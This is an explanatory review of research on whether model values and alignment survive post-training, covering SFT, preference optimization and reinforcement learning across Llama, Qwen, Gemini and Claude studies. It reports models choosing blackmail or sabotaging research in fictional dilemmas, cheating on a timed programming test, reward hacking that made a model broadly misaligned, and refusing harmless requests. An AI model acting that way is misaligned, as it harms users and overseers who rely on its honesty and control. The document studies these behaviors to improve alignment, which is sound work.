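Capabilities can survive while a model's opinions change. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' positions on topics such as immigration and abortion throughout post-training. They started with base Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and asked 550 questions on 11 topics. GPT-4o rated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic.

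SFT changed these positions quickly, and the direction depended on the data. After SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's neutral share on immigration rose by 38 percentage points. The neutral share came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. After SFT on Alpaca, it barely changed, and support rose by 15 points. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

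The researchers then trained the models further on two standard preference datasets. They used DPO, SimPO (a related method without a reference model) and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores the model's own answers with a reward model. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this phase caused little or no change. Their figures for one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, show somewhat more movement:

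| Change in share of supportive answers | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 points | +7 points | +11 points |
| Immigration | +11 points | +2 points | +18 points |
| Climate change | +20 points | +1 point | +27 points |

Some of these shifts are as large as the one SFT on Alpaca produced on immigration. The evidence that SFT has a strong effect is therefore better than the evidence that later training changes almost nothing.

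Standard preference pairs often differ more in style than in opinion, so the researchers generated opposing answers to 9,453 prompts and rewarded either the supportive or the opposing side. On immigration, rewarding supportive answers raised the small Llama model's support by 53 points with DPO and 15 with SimPO. Rewarding opposing answers with DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition. PPO changed support by no more than 2 points in either direction.

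PPO changed the model's positions least, even though it would normally use more compute than DPO on the same prompts because it has to generate and score answers. The likely reason is that PPO penalizes the model for moving away from the SFT model. When the researchers weakened this penalty, the model moved more, so PPO's small effect here is partly a result of the settings, not a fixed property of reinforcement learning.

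Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026) examines the same question in much larger models. The researchers gave SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the production models, which had also been through the remaining training stages, including reinforcement learning. The comparison covered:

- choices in ethical dilemmas, and whether the model recognized that it was in a test
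- unsafe answers to harmful requests, and refusals of harmless ones
- cheating on a programming task with a timing test
- various behaviors in responses to 50,000 anonymized user prompts

The SFT-only and production models produced "remarkably similar" results. This suggests that pretraining and SFT together account for most of these behaviors, and that later stages changed them little. The researchers did not expect this result and caution that it may not apply to other model families or future versions of Gemini.

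The comparison gives no compute figures, so it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning the behaviors survived. It also doesn't rule out an indirect influence from reinforcement learning. If earlier models trained by reinforcement learning wrote some of the SFT examples, the new models could have learned those models' behaviors through SFT.

Removing examples of a bad behavior from the SFT data often fails to remove the behavior from the model. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examines three traits that persist in this way: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived scenario. So the number of examples that openly show a trait is a poor guide to how strongly SFT teaches it.

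### Differences that remain after reinforcement learning

Kutasov and colleagues tested more directly whether alignment gains from earlier training survive reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a model in the class of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smaller model line:

| Training on documents about Claude's constitution | SFT before reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| No | General conversations and agent tasks |
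| Yes | The same general data |
| Yes | High-quality examples about avoiding harm |
| Yes | High-quality answers about the model's values and beliefs |

All four versions then went through reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmless behavior. During this training, the researchers repeatedly measured harmful choices, such as blackmail or sabotaging research, in fictional dilemmas. They also measured agreement with the constitution and scores on a broader automated alignment test. According to the shorter account by Kutasov and colleagues, the versions that began more aligned kept their lead on all these measures, with both fewer harmful actions and more admirable ones.

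The results are given as curves rather than final percentages. A separate experiment with constitution documents and fictional stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, which gives a sense of how large the effect can be before reinforcement learning. It doesn't measure how much of that effect survived reinforcement learning.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning does not automatically erase gains from earlier training. But the rewards here pushed every version toward harmless behavior, so they reinforced what the documents had taught. The model trained without constitution documents improved too. A test of whether reinforcement learning erases earlier gains would train the model on something unrelated, such as mathematics. Anthropic describes other ways of improving alignment in *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, but says it did not test whether the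 gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning can leave earlier tendencies in place in situations its tasks do not cover. Most of the alignment training for the Claude 4 models was ordinary chat without software tools, and the models sometimes still chose blackmail when acting as agents. A scaled-down version of the training on a smaller model reduced such behavior only slightly before progress stopped. The researchers think the models fell back on expectations from pretraining in situations that later training had not covered.

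Adding tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to the chat tasks reduced harmful choices in the agent tests somewhat faster, even though the user requests stayed the same and the model never needed the tools. Alignment in new situations therefore depended on the variety of the reinforcement learning tasks as well as the amount of training.

### How long behavior from reinforcement learning lasts

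Very few studies test this directly. The study of models trained broadly in beneficial traits comes closest, but it cannot show whether reinforcement learning makes a behavior more durable than SFT would. *RL's Razor*, *Value Drifts* and the constitution experiment measure what happens to earlier learning during reinforcement learning or preference optimization, but none adds a further training phase to test whether the new behavior lasts.

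Reinforcement learning often strengthens something the model could already do, so the behavior may last because other knowledge continues to support it. But if success requires only a small change to the model, a small amount of later training might undo it. The LoRA experiments show that a small set of weights can hold the change, but they do not test how easily later training can reverse it.

A useful experiment would train two copies of the same model, one by SFT and the other by reinforcement learning, until both showed a behavior equally often. Both copies would then train on the same unrelated data. Repeating this with different numbers of reinforcement learning attempts would show whether more reinforcement learning makes a behavior last longer. The researchers would also need to measure how far each copy had diverged from the original model, because two copies with the same score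 could have changed by very different amounts.

### When the reward conflicts with earlier training

The favorable results may not hold when reinforcement learning rewards the opposite of what the model learned before. *RL's Razor* predicts small changes when some successful answers are already common. If almost every successful answer breaks an earlier rule, even the closest successful model must differ greatly from the original. For a model that breaks the rule once in 10,000 attempts, the minimum divergence for complete success is log₂(10,000), or 13.3 bits, compared with 0.32 bits in the earlier example.

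Violations of the rule are rare at first, which protects it, because reinforcement learning can reward a violation only after the model produces one. Suppose the model could cheat on every attempt but does so once in 10,000. A run of 10,000 attempts would contain no cheating about 37% of the time. A run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's would contain about 530 cases even if the rate never rose, and each reward for cheating would tend to raise it. The risk therefore depends on the number of attempts and the starting rate. If both stayed the same, a larger pretraining run would reduce reinforcement learning's share of compute without reducing the risk.

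This calculation leaves out penalties for moving away from the original model, which could slow or limit the change, as they did with PPO in *Value Drifts*. But the danger did appear in Jose and Stastny's experiment, where reinforcement learning on exploitable tasks made a model broadly misaligned despite midtraining meant to prevent this. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their document training would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.
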